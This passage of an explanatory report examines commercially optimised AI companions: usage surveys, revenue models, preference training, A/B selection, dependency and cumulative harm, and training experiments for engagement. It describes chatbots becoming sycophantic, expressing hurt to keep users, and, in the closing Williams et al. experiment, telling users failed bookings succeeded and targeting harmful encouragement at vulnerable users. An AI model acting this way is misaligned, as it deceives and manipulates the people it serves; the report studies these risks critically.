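# Dependency and cumulative harm from commercially optimised AI companions

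## AI companions, how they make money, and what dependency means

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship, such as a friend, a partner or someone to confide in. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, but many people also use chatbots sold for other purposes as companions. The earliest chatbots, such as ELIZA in the 1960s, followed a script, and users soon ran into its limits. Current ones run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can converse about almost anything. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, point out that these systems also adapt to a user's history, so they can reproduce things like emotional attunement and shared rituals.

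Companies earn more from an AI companion when people come back to it, stay longer and pay. Critics fear that this incentive favours products that people find hard to leave, and that harm builds up over months in ways that checking individual replies would miss.

### The products

Replika and Character.AI are the best-known apps made for companionship. Replika users choose their companion's role, and *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) lists friend, girlfriend, boyfriend, wife and husband among the options. The app's website promises a companion "Always here to listen and talk. Always on your side," as quoted in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a critical survey of the market by the US advocacy group Public Citizen. Character.AI offers a large cast of characters instead of one partner. Public Citizen reports that it has 20 million monthly users and average daily use as high as 93 minutes,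 18 minutes more than TikTok. Hundreds of smaller apps compete with these two, and the analytics firm Appfigures counted 337 companion products that earn revenue, more than a third of them released in 2025.

General assistants such as ChatGPT are a different kind of product, but they have so many users that they are at least as important here. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. If one in fifty of them used it as a companion, that group would outnumber Character.AI's monthly audience. The two kinds of product are also becoming more alike. xAI gave its Grok assistant a companion mode with animated characters for paying subscribers. In May 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more personalised, which could increase people's reliance on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default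 ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

The newest products are personal agents, which carry out tasks as well as talk. Meta launched one called Muse for American adults in September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks* reports that users pick its name, avatar and tone. They message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) quotes an earlier promise by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". Its listed duties included improving the user's relationships.

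OpenAI's agents, called Dots, came out the same month and reached the $20-a-month ChatGPT plan in December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents them as assistants that learn what matters to a user and help before the user asks. Subscribers can phone their Dot, and some can text it. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* explains that subscribers cannot delete individual memories and must delete the whole Dot to clear what it has retained. Neither company markets its agent as a companion, but ChatGPT became one for many people without that marketing, and these agents have a lasting memory and can act without waiting for a message.

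### How many people use AI this way

Recent estimates for adults run from 4% to 35%, and most of that spread comes from the wording of the question.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and reported the results in *Americans and AI 2026*. About half of the adults used chatbots. In separate questions, 4% of all adults said they had ever used them "for companionship" and 10% "for emotional support or advice". Among chatbot users, the shares were 8% and 20%. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as adults overall to use chatbots for emotional support.

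Three months later, an Elon University survey put the share at 27%. For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), YouGov screened 4,268 adult internet users and counted anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months. Amusement was by far the most common purpose, at 66% of those counted. Only 20% had turned to AI for company when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. That 20% is about 5% of all internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%. The two surveys therefore found similar rates of use for companionship, but Elon's 27% also includes people who used AI for other purposes. This distinction is easily lost. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* gives what looks like the same 27% as the share of Americans who use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, and doesn't mention entertainment.

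The highest figure comes from Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults in which 35% said they had used a companion app. That includes anyone who had ever used one, and 10% of the sample had done so only once. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as a companion app. Pew found that just 3% of adults use Character.AI, so some of Verasight's respondents were probably thinking of ChatGPT. The share who called themselves frequent users, 8%, is a more useful figure.

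In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults in Britain before a trial of companion-like AI. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The sample matched the census, although people who sign up for a month of chatbot conversations may like chatbots more than most people do. Among those who had used AI in this way, 68% had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT and 5% a product made for companionship. Similarly, 83% of the companion users in Elon's American data had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. A study that recruits only from Replika or Character.AI therefore covers a small and unusual part of the people who use AI for companionship.

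Figures for teenagers are higher and vary just as widely. Common Sense Media, a children's media group, found in 2025 that nearly three-quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and over half did so at least a few times a month, as Public Citizen reports. Nguyen and colleagues cite Pew, which asked narrower questions and found 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support. The Center for Democracy and Technology got 42% by asking students about themselves "or a friend", so its figure can't show what share of students use companions themselves.

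### Revenue, and what each kind rewards

Companion companies have four main sources of money, and each makes a different measure of use valuable.

Character.AI and Replika both sell subscriptions. Character.AI offers its core chat for free and charges $9.99 a month for faster replies, priority access and voice calls. Sacra's *Character.AI* estimates that the company's revenue reached an annual rate of $30 million in July 2025. Even if all of it had come from subscriptions, that would mean about 250,000 subscribers, or little more than 1% of monthly users. Replika charges for more of the relationship itself, including voice calls, roleplay and relationship modes. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* puts Replika's monthly users at a tenth of Character.AI's and its revenue at $24 million or more. Both companies benefit from raising conversion, the share of free users who start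 to pay, and retention, the share of users who are still there after a given time.

In-app purchases let a company charge the same user repeatedly, so the important measure is spending per active user, and a few heavy spenders can matter more than everyone else. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* reports that the developers of Linky AI, an app that uses this model, took in $700,000 through the Apple and Google stores in one month.

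Advertising revenue depends on attention, so companies that sell ads benefit when people use their products longer and more often. Character.AI has sold ad space in its social feed to companies such as Yelp. Meta, which depends on advertising revenue, says it keeps conversations with Muse out of its advertising systems, according to NDTV Profit's *Meet Muse*. Muse is free for most uses, with plans at $20 and $100 a month for people who need more computing power.

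The fourth source is investors. Character.AI had raised $193 million, more than six times its estimated yearly revenue. A company in that position has to use its monthly users, growth and retention to show that it could earn a lot later.

Public Citizen argues that the attention economy pushes companies to maximise the number of users, the time they spend and the personal information they reveal. This argument fits advertising well but flat subscriptions less well, because an extra hour of a subscriber's chat uses computing power that the company pays for and brings in nothing unless it makes the user more likely to renew. Most people who pay for the large assistants do so by subscription, and OpenAI reports more than 100 million paying subscribers. Assistant apps earned $4.33 billion worldwide in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *GenAI, social apps drive non-gaming app revenues past gaming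 in 2025*, against roughly $120 million for companion apps. For most people who use AI as a companion, then, the relevant commercial pressure is to keep them subscribed, and long sessions matter to the business only as far as they help with that.

### How preferences and tests shape a chatbot

A chatbot's manner comes largely from a second stage of training. Once a model has learned from text, its developer has it write two or more replies to the same message and asks people which they prefer. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends on the gap between their scores:

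P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of two points gives about 88%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. A company can also use the reward model as a filter, so that the chatbot drafts several replies and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

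The chatbot learns to give the kinds of replies that raters liked. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trace sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, partly to raters who prefer agreement, though Public Citizen notes that models show some of it before this stage of training. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people use the product for months. A reply that raters prefer in a single comparison can still be bad for a user to hear every evening.

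In an A/B test of the finished product, the company randomly assigns users to the old version or a new one, compares the groups on measures such as messages per day or the share still active after two weeks, and usually releases the version that does better. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the change. But the company learns only about the effects it measured, over the period it measured them. A version that raises two-week retention can therefore win the test even if it leaves some users lonelier after six months.

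### From frequent use to dependency

People use the word "dependent" loosely about chatbots, and at least five different things hide behind it.

Frequent use does not by itself show attachment, since someone who talks to a chatbot every night may be practising Spanish. Attachment is an emotional bond, which shows in missing the chatbot or feeling safer for having it. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard researcher who studies companion apps, told the Harvard Gazette that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. According to De Freitas, the danger is that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next. In the Elon survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot if they had to stop, and 36% said they would not miss it at all. The 24% are attached in this sense, but that does not show that they are worse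 off. Among all the companion users, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, and 16% said they felt worse.

Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for emotional support, and Nguyen and colleagues also treat it as harmless in itself. They use "emotional overreliance" only for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, for example when the user struggles to break off or hands important judgments over to the chatbot. They have a good reason to define it by the quality of the reliance rather than the amount. A doctor overrelies on a diagnostic program when the program is wrong and the doctor accepts its answer anyway. There is no similar test for emotional support, because comfort isn't correct or incorrect in the way a diagnosis is, and nobody can say how many hours of it are too many.

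Dependency here means that, over time, a person keeps seeking the AI, finds it hard to stop, and carries on even though the benefit is falling or the harm is growing. The third part separates dependency from a good habit. It draws on a distinction in psychology between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two normally rise and fall together, but in addiction people go on wanting what they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues report early signs of this gap between wanting and liking in their four-week trial. They also stress that severe dependency is rare with most activities, and that more often the problem is milder, with the activity taking time away from sleep, exercise or friends.

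A single survey cannot establish dependency in this sense. It can record heavy use and strong feelings on one day, but researchers can detect falling benefit only by measuring the same person more than once.

### Harm that appears only over many replies

Safety tests for chatbots mostly score one reply at a time, so they can miss trajectory-level harm, which comes from the course of many exchanges.

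One way harm accumulates is through repeated exposure. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in every 1,000, independently each time. The chance of at least one such reply among n is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 0.1% for a single reply, which would look very good in a test report, but it rises to about 95% over 3,000 replies. A user who spends 93 minutes a day on an app and gets one reply a minute would receive 3,000 in just over a month. To keep the risk over 3,000 replies below 1%, the failure rate would have to fall to about 1 in 300,000.

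Exposure also varies widely between users. Nguyen and colleagues analysed chat histories that Replika and Character.AI users had donated to an earlier study. The mean was 439 messages per person, and the median was 47. If the chatbot wrote half of those messages, then at the same failure rate a person with the mean number of messages would have a 20% chance of receiving at least one dangerous reply, and a person with the median number would have about a 2% chance.

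Treating failures as independent is a simplification that can be wrong in either direction. If failures cluster in a few kinds of conversation, most users will never encounter one and a few will encounter many. The failure rate can also rise as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. It said ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates those safeguards.

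Harm can also build up when no single reply is bad. If a user is nervous about meeting friends and the chatbot says a quiet night in is fine, the answer is kind and a reviewer would pass it. But if the user gets the same answer every weekend for half a year, the chatbot has helped them withdraw, even though a reviewer would still pass each reply. Nguyen and colleagues use this kind of case, in which repeated support reinforces withdrawal from other people, to argue for judging patterns across conversations. Evaluators can estimate the rate of rare failures by testing more replies, but here there is no failure rate to estimate, so they have to read the conversation history.

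## The theoretical case that the market rewards dependency

The theoretical case for worrying about commercial AI companions starts from the fact that return visits are easier to measure than wellbeing. A company can check its logs to see whether someone came back yesterday, but to learn whether a chatbot has helped them withdraw from their friends, it would have to follow them for months and ask about much besides the chatbot. Companies therefore keep the versions of a product that bring people back, even though some of what brings people back does them no good. After enough rounds of testing, the product may retain users in ways that nobody at the company intended. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Companion Piece*, adds that users will mostly fall into the most engaging and profitable version by default.

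Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the measurement problem as one of credit assignment. When an outcome appears weeks after a conversation, a developer can't tell which of hundreds of replies caused it, so training relies instead on immediate signals such as approval and engagement. In their example, a user keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals and is told each time that the other person is probably just busy. Rating each reply on its own would not penalise that answer.

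### A/B testing as selection

An A/B test works a little like natural selection. Developers change something, perhaps for reasons unrelated to retention, and keep the change if the metrics do not get worse. Changes to a language model often have side effects, because a line added to its instructions for one rare case can affect every conversation. If a side effect makes the chatbot more agreeable, or makes it end every reply with a new question, and people return more often as a result, the company releases that side effect along with the intended change.

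This pressure has probably been weak so far. A test that ends in "release" or "don't release" provides at most one bit of information about what keeps users coming back. A company running 200 tests a year would therefore get at most 200 bits to shape its product, while a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons could get up to 100,000. The pressure would grow if companies generated and tested variants automatically, or if they trained models directly on data about whether users return.

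Even a weak filter can let through a harmful update. A hypothetical companion app with 100 million users is choosing between two updates. Update A makes the chatbot more helpful and raises the number of users who return each day by 1%. Update B adds reassurance and makes the chatbot less likely to end a chat. It raises that number by 3% and harms 1 user in 500. If the company releases whichever update raises the number more, it releases B and harms 200,000 people.

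A wellbeing survey might not reveal the harm. If the harmed users each dropped 10 points on a 100-point scale and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.02 points. If scores typically vary by 20 points from person to person, the company would need about 16 million respondents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Some of the harmed users would probably also open the app more often, so they would count as successes in the test. Looking separately at the heaviest users would give the company a much better chance of noticing the harm. The harm rate is made up, and the example can't show that real updates resemble B, but it does show that a company could release an update like B in good faith.

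### A map of causes and harms

Commercial selection is one of several ways a companion can acquire harmful traits. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) links eight causes to eighteen traits, and those traits to eleven harms, which range from lost time and money to death. The causes include commercial incentives, training objectives such as engagement, training data, short design cycles and the absence of settled norms for relationships with machines.

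The map links high attachment anxiety, meaning needy or jealous behaviour, to more than one cause. In one pathway, a company trains its chatbot for engagement, and the chatbot learns to express hurt when the user leaves. The user then sees friends less often to avoid upsetting it, and those friendships weaken. The map also links the trait to training data, because novels and internet forums contain plenty of jealous lovers. Users may also ask for it. Character.AI, for example, has hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend". A company with no interest in engagement could therefore still produce a jealous companion.

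Knox and colleagues present every arrow in their map as a hypothesis. They collected traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and kept those they found plausibly harmful. They don't estimate how strong each effect is, so nobody can use the map to work out whether commercial incentives matter more than training data. The map also mostly leaves out feedback loops, such as loneliness leading to heavy use, which leads to more loneliness.

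They define harm by comparing the user's situation with two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. A user who is worse off than in either alternative has been harmed. A company therefore can't prove its companion harmless just by showing that its users do better than people who have no companion.

### Depth, stability and persuasiveness

Companies have reasons to want deeper, more stable and more persuasive relationships, and each of these properties can help or harm the user.

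A deeper relationship with a companion makes it harder to replace. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) takes three features from the psychology of human relationships: each party affects the other, neither can be replaced by someone else, and past exchanges shape later ones. Personalisation strengthens all three. A user who has spent a year teaching a chatbot about their life has a reason not to cancel, and Replika's pricing shows that a company can charge for closeness.

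A deep relationship with a companion can change what the user wants. Alignment research has often assumed that people's preferences exist before a system learns them. If months of conversation have helped to form those preferences, the user's satisfaction is weaker evidence that the companion is good for them. But a companion that knows a user well could notice that they have stopped mentioning their friends, and the user might take an unwelcome remark better from one they know.

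Companies profit from keeping a companion's personality stable because users attached to it may leave when it changes. Stability also protects those users from a real loss. Knox and colleagues recall the mourning ceremonies held in Japan after Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs, and the ChatGPT users who grieved when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its main interface.

An AI companion that never changes or leaves gives the user no natural occasion to stop. Human friendships often fade when people move away or their lives diverge, but the user of an AI companion has to end the relationship deliberately. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of their companion if they could no longer talk to it. Each month also adds shared history that the user would lose by leaving. Stability makes a bad relationship harder to repair too, because if a chatbot has been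 encouraging a delusion, an update that stops it may feel to the user like a bereavement.

Designers could build gentler endings into AI companions. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, died of neglect and upset the children who owned them, but others grew up, found a partner and moved out. A company that charges by the month has little financial reason to copy the second design.

Persuasiveness is most directly profitable when there is something to sell, whether an upgrade, a renewal or an advertiser's product. Knox and colleagues expect companions to be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots because they know the user intimately and the user is attached to them. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and said it does not optimise for time spent. It also anticipated users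 asking questions about an advertisement in conversation before buying. Keeping answers separate from advertising removes the most obvious way to turn attachment into sales, but a chatbot can also make money without advertising by persuading users not to leave.

Of the three properties, persuasiveness depends most on the goal behind it. The skill that persuades someone to return to a companion could also persuade them to see a doctor or ring their sister, but a company that tests only whether users return would never learn whether they saw the doctor.

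### How agreement can mislead a rational user

Selection for approval might favour sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to test whether only careless people would be misled by it. The simulated user is a perfect Bayesian, who always updates her beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source.

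The user wants to know whether something is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the model it is true, but she starts at 50%. Each round then has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, choosing each side as often as her current belief implies. At 70% confidence, she voices that side 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
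3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply best supports what she just said, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it reports one of the two real pieces at random.
4. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each misleading reply multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5, and each accurate reply divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues count a catastrophic spiral when she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood, which takes twelve more misleading replies than accurate ones. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π.

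With an impartial chatbot, spirals were very rare. With a completely sycophantic one, half of the simulated users spiralled, because the chatbot confirmed whichever view they voiced first. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic (π = 0.1), spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. The user calculates correctly, but she treats each reply as a fair sample of the evidence when the chatbot may have chosen it to match her last message. If she voices a slight lean towards the falsehood, a sycophantic reply gives her evidence for it, which makes her more likely to voice it again. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer at every rate.

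Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first restricted the chatbot to true statements, which made spirals less frequent but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still select truths that suited the user. The second told the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her estimate how much. This helped more when sycophancy was extreme, because she could detect it, but the rate of spirals stayed above the baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. With both remedies in place, the rate still rose with π. For warned users, a sycophantic chatbot limited to true statements did more damage than one that could lie, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

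The model is a better account of delusion than of dependency. Its only outcome is what the user believes, so it leaves out attachment, time spent and withdrawal. It also leaves out most of her life, since she hears from nobody except the chatbot for 100 rounds. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, point out that a chatbot can agree with a user or invite a bond, and can do either without the other. For example, it can agree with a false mathematical claim without inviting a bond.

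Real people have also proved more resistant to sycophancy, at least in short conversations. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest, share money and estimate probabilities. After saying which way they leaned, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic version or no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those without a chatbot. The extra sycophancy weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, most of whom had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

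The likely explanation is that the replies, though flattering, still contained useful points that people had not considered. The finding is good evidence against applying the Bayesian model to everyday advice, but it is less informative about someone who spends months discussing one obsession with one chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also report averages, which can improve even while a few people spiral, as the wellbeing scores did in the invented example.

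### Could the market correct itself?

Defenders of the industry can reply that people come back to things that help them. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes this argument, treating daily, weekly and monthly return as a sign of usefulness. The company says it looks less at time spent than at whether users did what they came to do, and adds that less time spent is often a sign that the product worked.

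There is a good theoretical reason to prefer return to time spent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person browsing a feed as two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants. The reflective self gets value from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each one. If an item is worth v while the interest lasts, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1, then on average:

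Items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit per visit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The following values are invented, with v = 1.5:

| Version of the product | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (p = 0.5, q = 0.9) | 11 | +4 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.95) | 21 | +9 |
| More compulsive (p = 0.8) | 14 | +1 |
| More compulsive still (p = 0.9) | 19 | −4 |

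Every change lengthens the visit, but only one helps the user. In the last row, the reflective self decides that visits aren't worth it and gives up the product, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going cold turkey. They assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the mistake comes from treating what users do as what they want, and a change in the platform's motive would not fix it.

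In this model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits are a fair signal of benefit and OpenAI is right to prefer them as a measure. But people also open apps out of habit, or because a notification arrives when they are lonely. If the impulsive self decides whether to open the app too, return visits are misleading in the same way as session length. Evidence is needed to tell which case is closer to the truth for companions, but the four-week British trial found early signs of a gap between wanting and liking, which is a reason not to assume that the reflective self decides.

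A related reply is that paying customers can leave. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a company choosing between advertising and subscriptions. It finds that the more the company values the future, the more it favours answers without advertisements, because good experiences lead people to stay and subscribe. Flat fees also discourage companies from seeking long sessions. TechSpot reports an analysis in which the heaviest possible use of some plans would cost far more at standard developer prices than the subscription, although the analysts tested coding and agent tasks rather than companionship. Neither point settles the matter. The economic model assumes that people stay because of good experiences and leaves out users who stay because leaving hurts.

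Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the competition argument its most careful form. They prove that a user can do nearly as well with several biased AI providers as with one perfectly aligned provider, if some weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own. Their example is a doctor consulting several AI systems that each favour a different company's drugs, so the biases cancel out. Providers of companions, however, may all share the same bias, wanting the user to keep coming back, and mixing their goals would not remove it.

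One version of the proof also assumes that the user evaluates every provider before choosing, but nobody can evaluate the effects of a two-year relationship during a one-week trial. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) finds that competition protects each user more reliably when providers tailor their behaviour to individuals. With companions, the same tailoring also makes it harder to switch providers.

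The best evidence against the market argument comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. Across 54 other models from eight companies, sycophancy showed no clear upward trend over time. So a company can't count on flattery to keep users, at least when they want help with a decision. People who want company may have different tastes, and companies can also bring people back in other ways. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. Selecting models for user approval would also lead to that level, which could still be too high for some users' good.

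Companies also have reason to avoid scandal. OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in 2025, and Knox and colleagues say lawsuits and bad publicity pushed Character.AI to bar under-18s from open-ended chats. This pressure works best against harms that make news. Most of the 200,000 people in the invented example might only sleep worse or see less of their friends, and few would connect that with an update. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, offers a cynical reading of OpenAI's advertising pledges, in which the company protects users' experience only enough to keep them from leaving in large numbers.

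Finally, adults may simply want these relationships. This objection has force, because an outsider who calls someone's main source of comfort a dependency may just be expressing distaste. Knox and colleagues distinguish what a person wants now from what they want to want, as with a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. A user who reflects on the relationship and still endorses it has a good claim to be left alone.

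Many choices are less free than that. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a six-month study of 18 adults in the United States who used general chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and gradually begun to confide in the chatbots. They valued having someone to talk to at once and without judgement, and many carried on despite worrying about dependence. One had given up therapy partly because of the cost. Another wished they had a person to talk to instead. The study recruited people who already used chatbots in this way every week, so it can't show how common such experiences are. But for people in this position, taking the chatbot away could do more harm than leaving it, and affordable therapy would give them more freedom of choice than either.

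### Selecting for wellbeing instead

Anderson and colleagues want companies to change what they select for, and propose that every provider offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users could choose a concierge that does as they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain why it disagreed, and the user could overrule it.

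Training such a mode requires a signal about effects beyond the next reply. The cheapest option is to score single replies for habits that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, although researchers would first have to check that those scores predict anything important. A more expensive option is a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive is to ask people weeks later whether they regret what they did, and to train on whole conversations that ended well.

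Critics could object that this invites surveillance and lets companies decide what a good life is. Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect little data, and that engagement targets already shape people's lives without anyone checking the results. They accept that defaults and labels can steer users even when users are formally free to choose, and want outsiders to audit those too.

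The proposal has a weakness that follows from the selection argument. The people who most need a coach may be the least likely to switch one on. And if the company decides whether to keep the mode by how often its users return, it will drop a coach that succeeds in sending people back to their friends.

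## Experiments that train models for engagement, warmth or persuasion

Training experiments can test part of the selection argument directly. Researchers train a model to raise a signal that a company would value, then compare it with a version without that training. The signal usually rose, but several of the models also began to flatter, deceive or make more mistakes, although nobody had set out to teach them this. Which faults appeared depended heavily on the signal.

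### Chai's filter for engaging replies

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour to make those chatbots more engaging.

Chai started with GPT-J, a small open model, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. It then built a reward model without paying anyone to rate replies. The training data were 50 million conversation excerpts, each ending in a chatbot reply. One version labelled a reply as good if the user kept talking afterwards, and another did so if the user did not press the button to request a different reply. The reward model learned to predict these labels, and Chai used it in the live app to choose among four drafts of each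 reply.

Irvine and colleagues write in their abstract that the filter lengthened conversations by up to 70% in A/B tests, but the largest increase in their results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. They also followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days, and the best filter raised retention by 30%. They published only relative changes, so this could mean that 13% of users remained instead of 10%, or 1.3% instead of 1%.

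The thirty-day test compared three filters with no filter:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The filter that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. A fairly innocent explanation is that people ask for a different reply when the first one is bad, so a filter that removes bad replies gives them a reason to come back. But Chai did not measure users' wellbeing, so the test can't show whether the people who stayed were better or worse off.

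The method also favours companies that already have many users. Training on ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5.

### Meta's training on live feedback

Chai filtered the replies but did not change the chatbot. Meta has since trained chatbots on signals from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can leave on a reply from the Meta AI assistant. Users leave a heart on only about one reply in 1,000, but those who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week.

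The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to hearts. In a live test with at least a million messages per version, a low weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a higher weight raised it by 28%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionable chat. However, the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the low weight and 16% with the higher one.

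The training also made the assistant say goodbye more, because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes repeated its farewell to a user who was still typing. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A company that wanted long conversations would not want either change, and Chai's signal for continued conversation would presumably have discouraged both. Training for approval and training for time spent can therefore push a chatbot in opposite directions.

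*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a longer programme at Meta that openly aimed at engagement. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta built 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also used predictions of whether a user would keep talking or leave a thumbs-up to help select training examples.

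Meta released eight of these versions after the public launch and ran a seven-day A/B test on each. Seven of the eight raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, the amount of use among people who used them at all. Some versions also added image generation, so not all of the gains came from better conversation.

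The twelfth version failed even though it scored unusually well with the reward model. Depth fell by 2.9% and its replies filled with emoji. In response, Meta limited how far later versions could outscore their predecessors. Nie and colleagues also concluded that users' reactions were too easy to exploit to be used as a direct training target. People tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and the researchers compare this to the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

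Across the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. Most users would probably welcome both changes, but a chatbot that lectures less may also give fewer warnings to someone who needs one. Nie and colleagues list no metric for loneliness or dependence.

### Manipulating only the users who reward it

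Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for the harms that the live tests left out, but they used simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users, played by other language models.
2. Each simulated user gives the equivalent of a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
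3. Training makes the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely.

The experiments used four settings. In therapy-style chats, the user wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In a booking service, the booking tool failed without the user being able to see it. In the third setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth they asked political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and theft, telling users that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views.

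Much of this follows from the design, because the simulated users approved of those replies. The more important result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to give the others sensible advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

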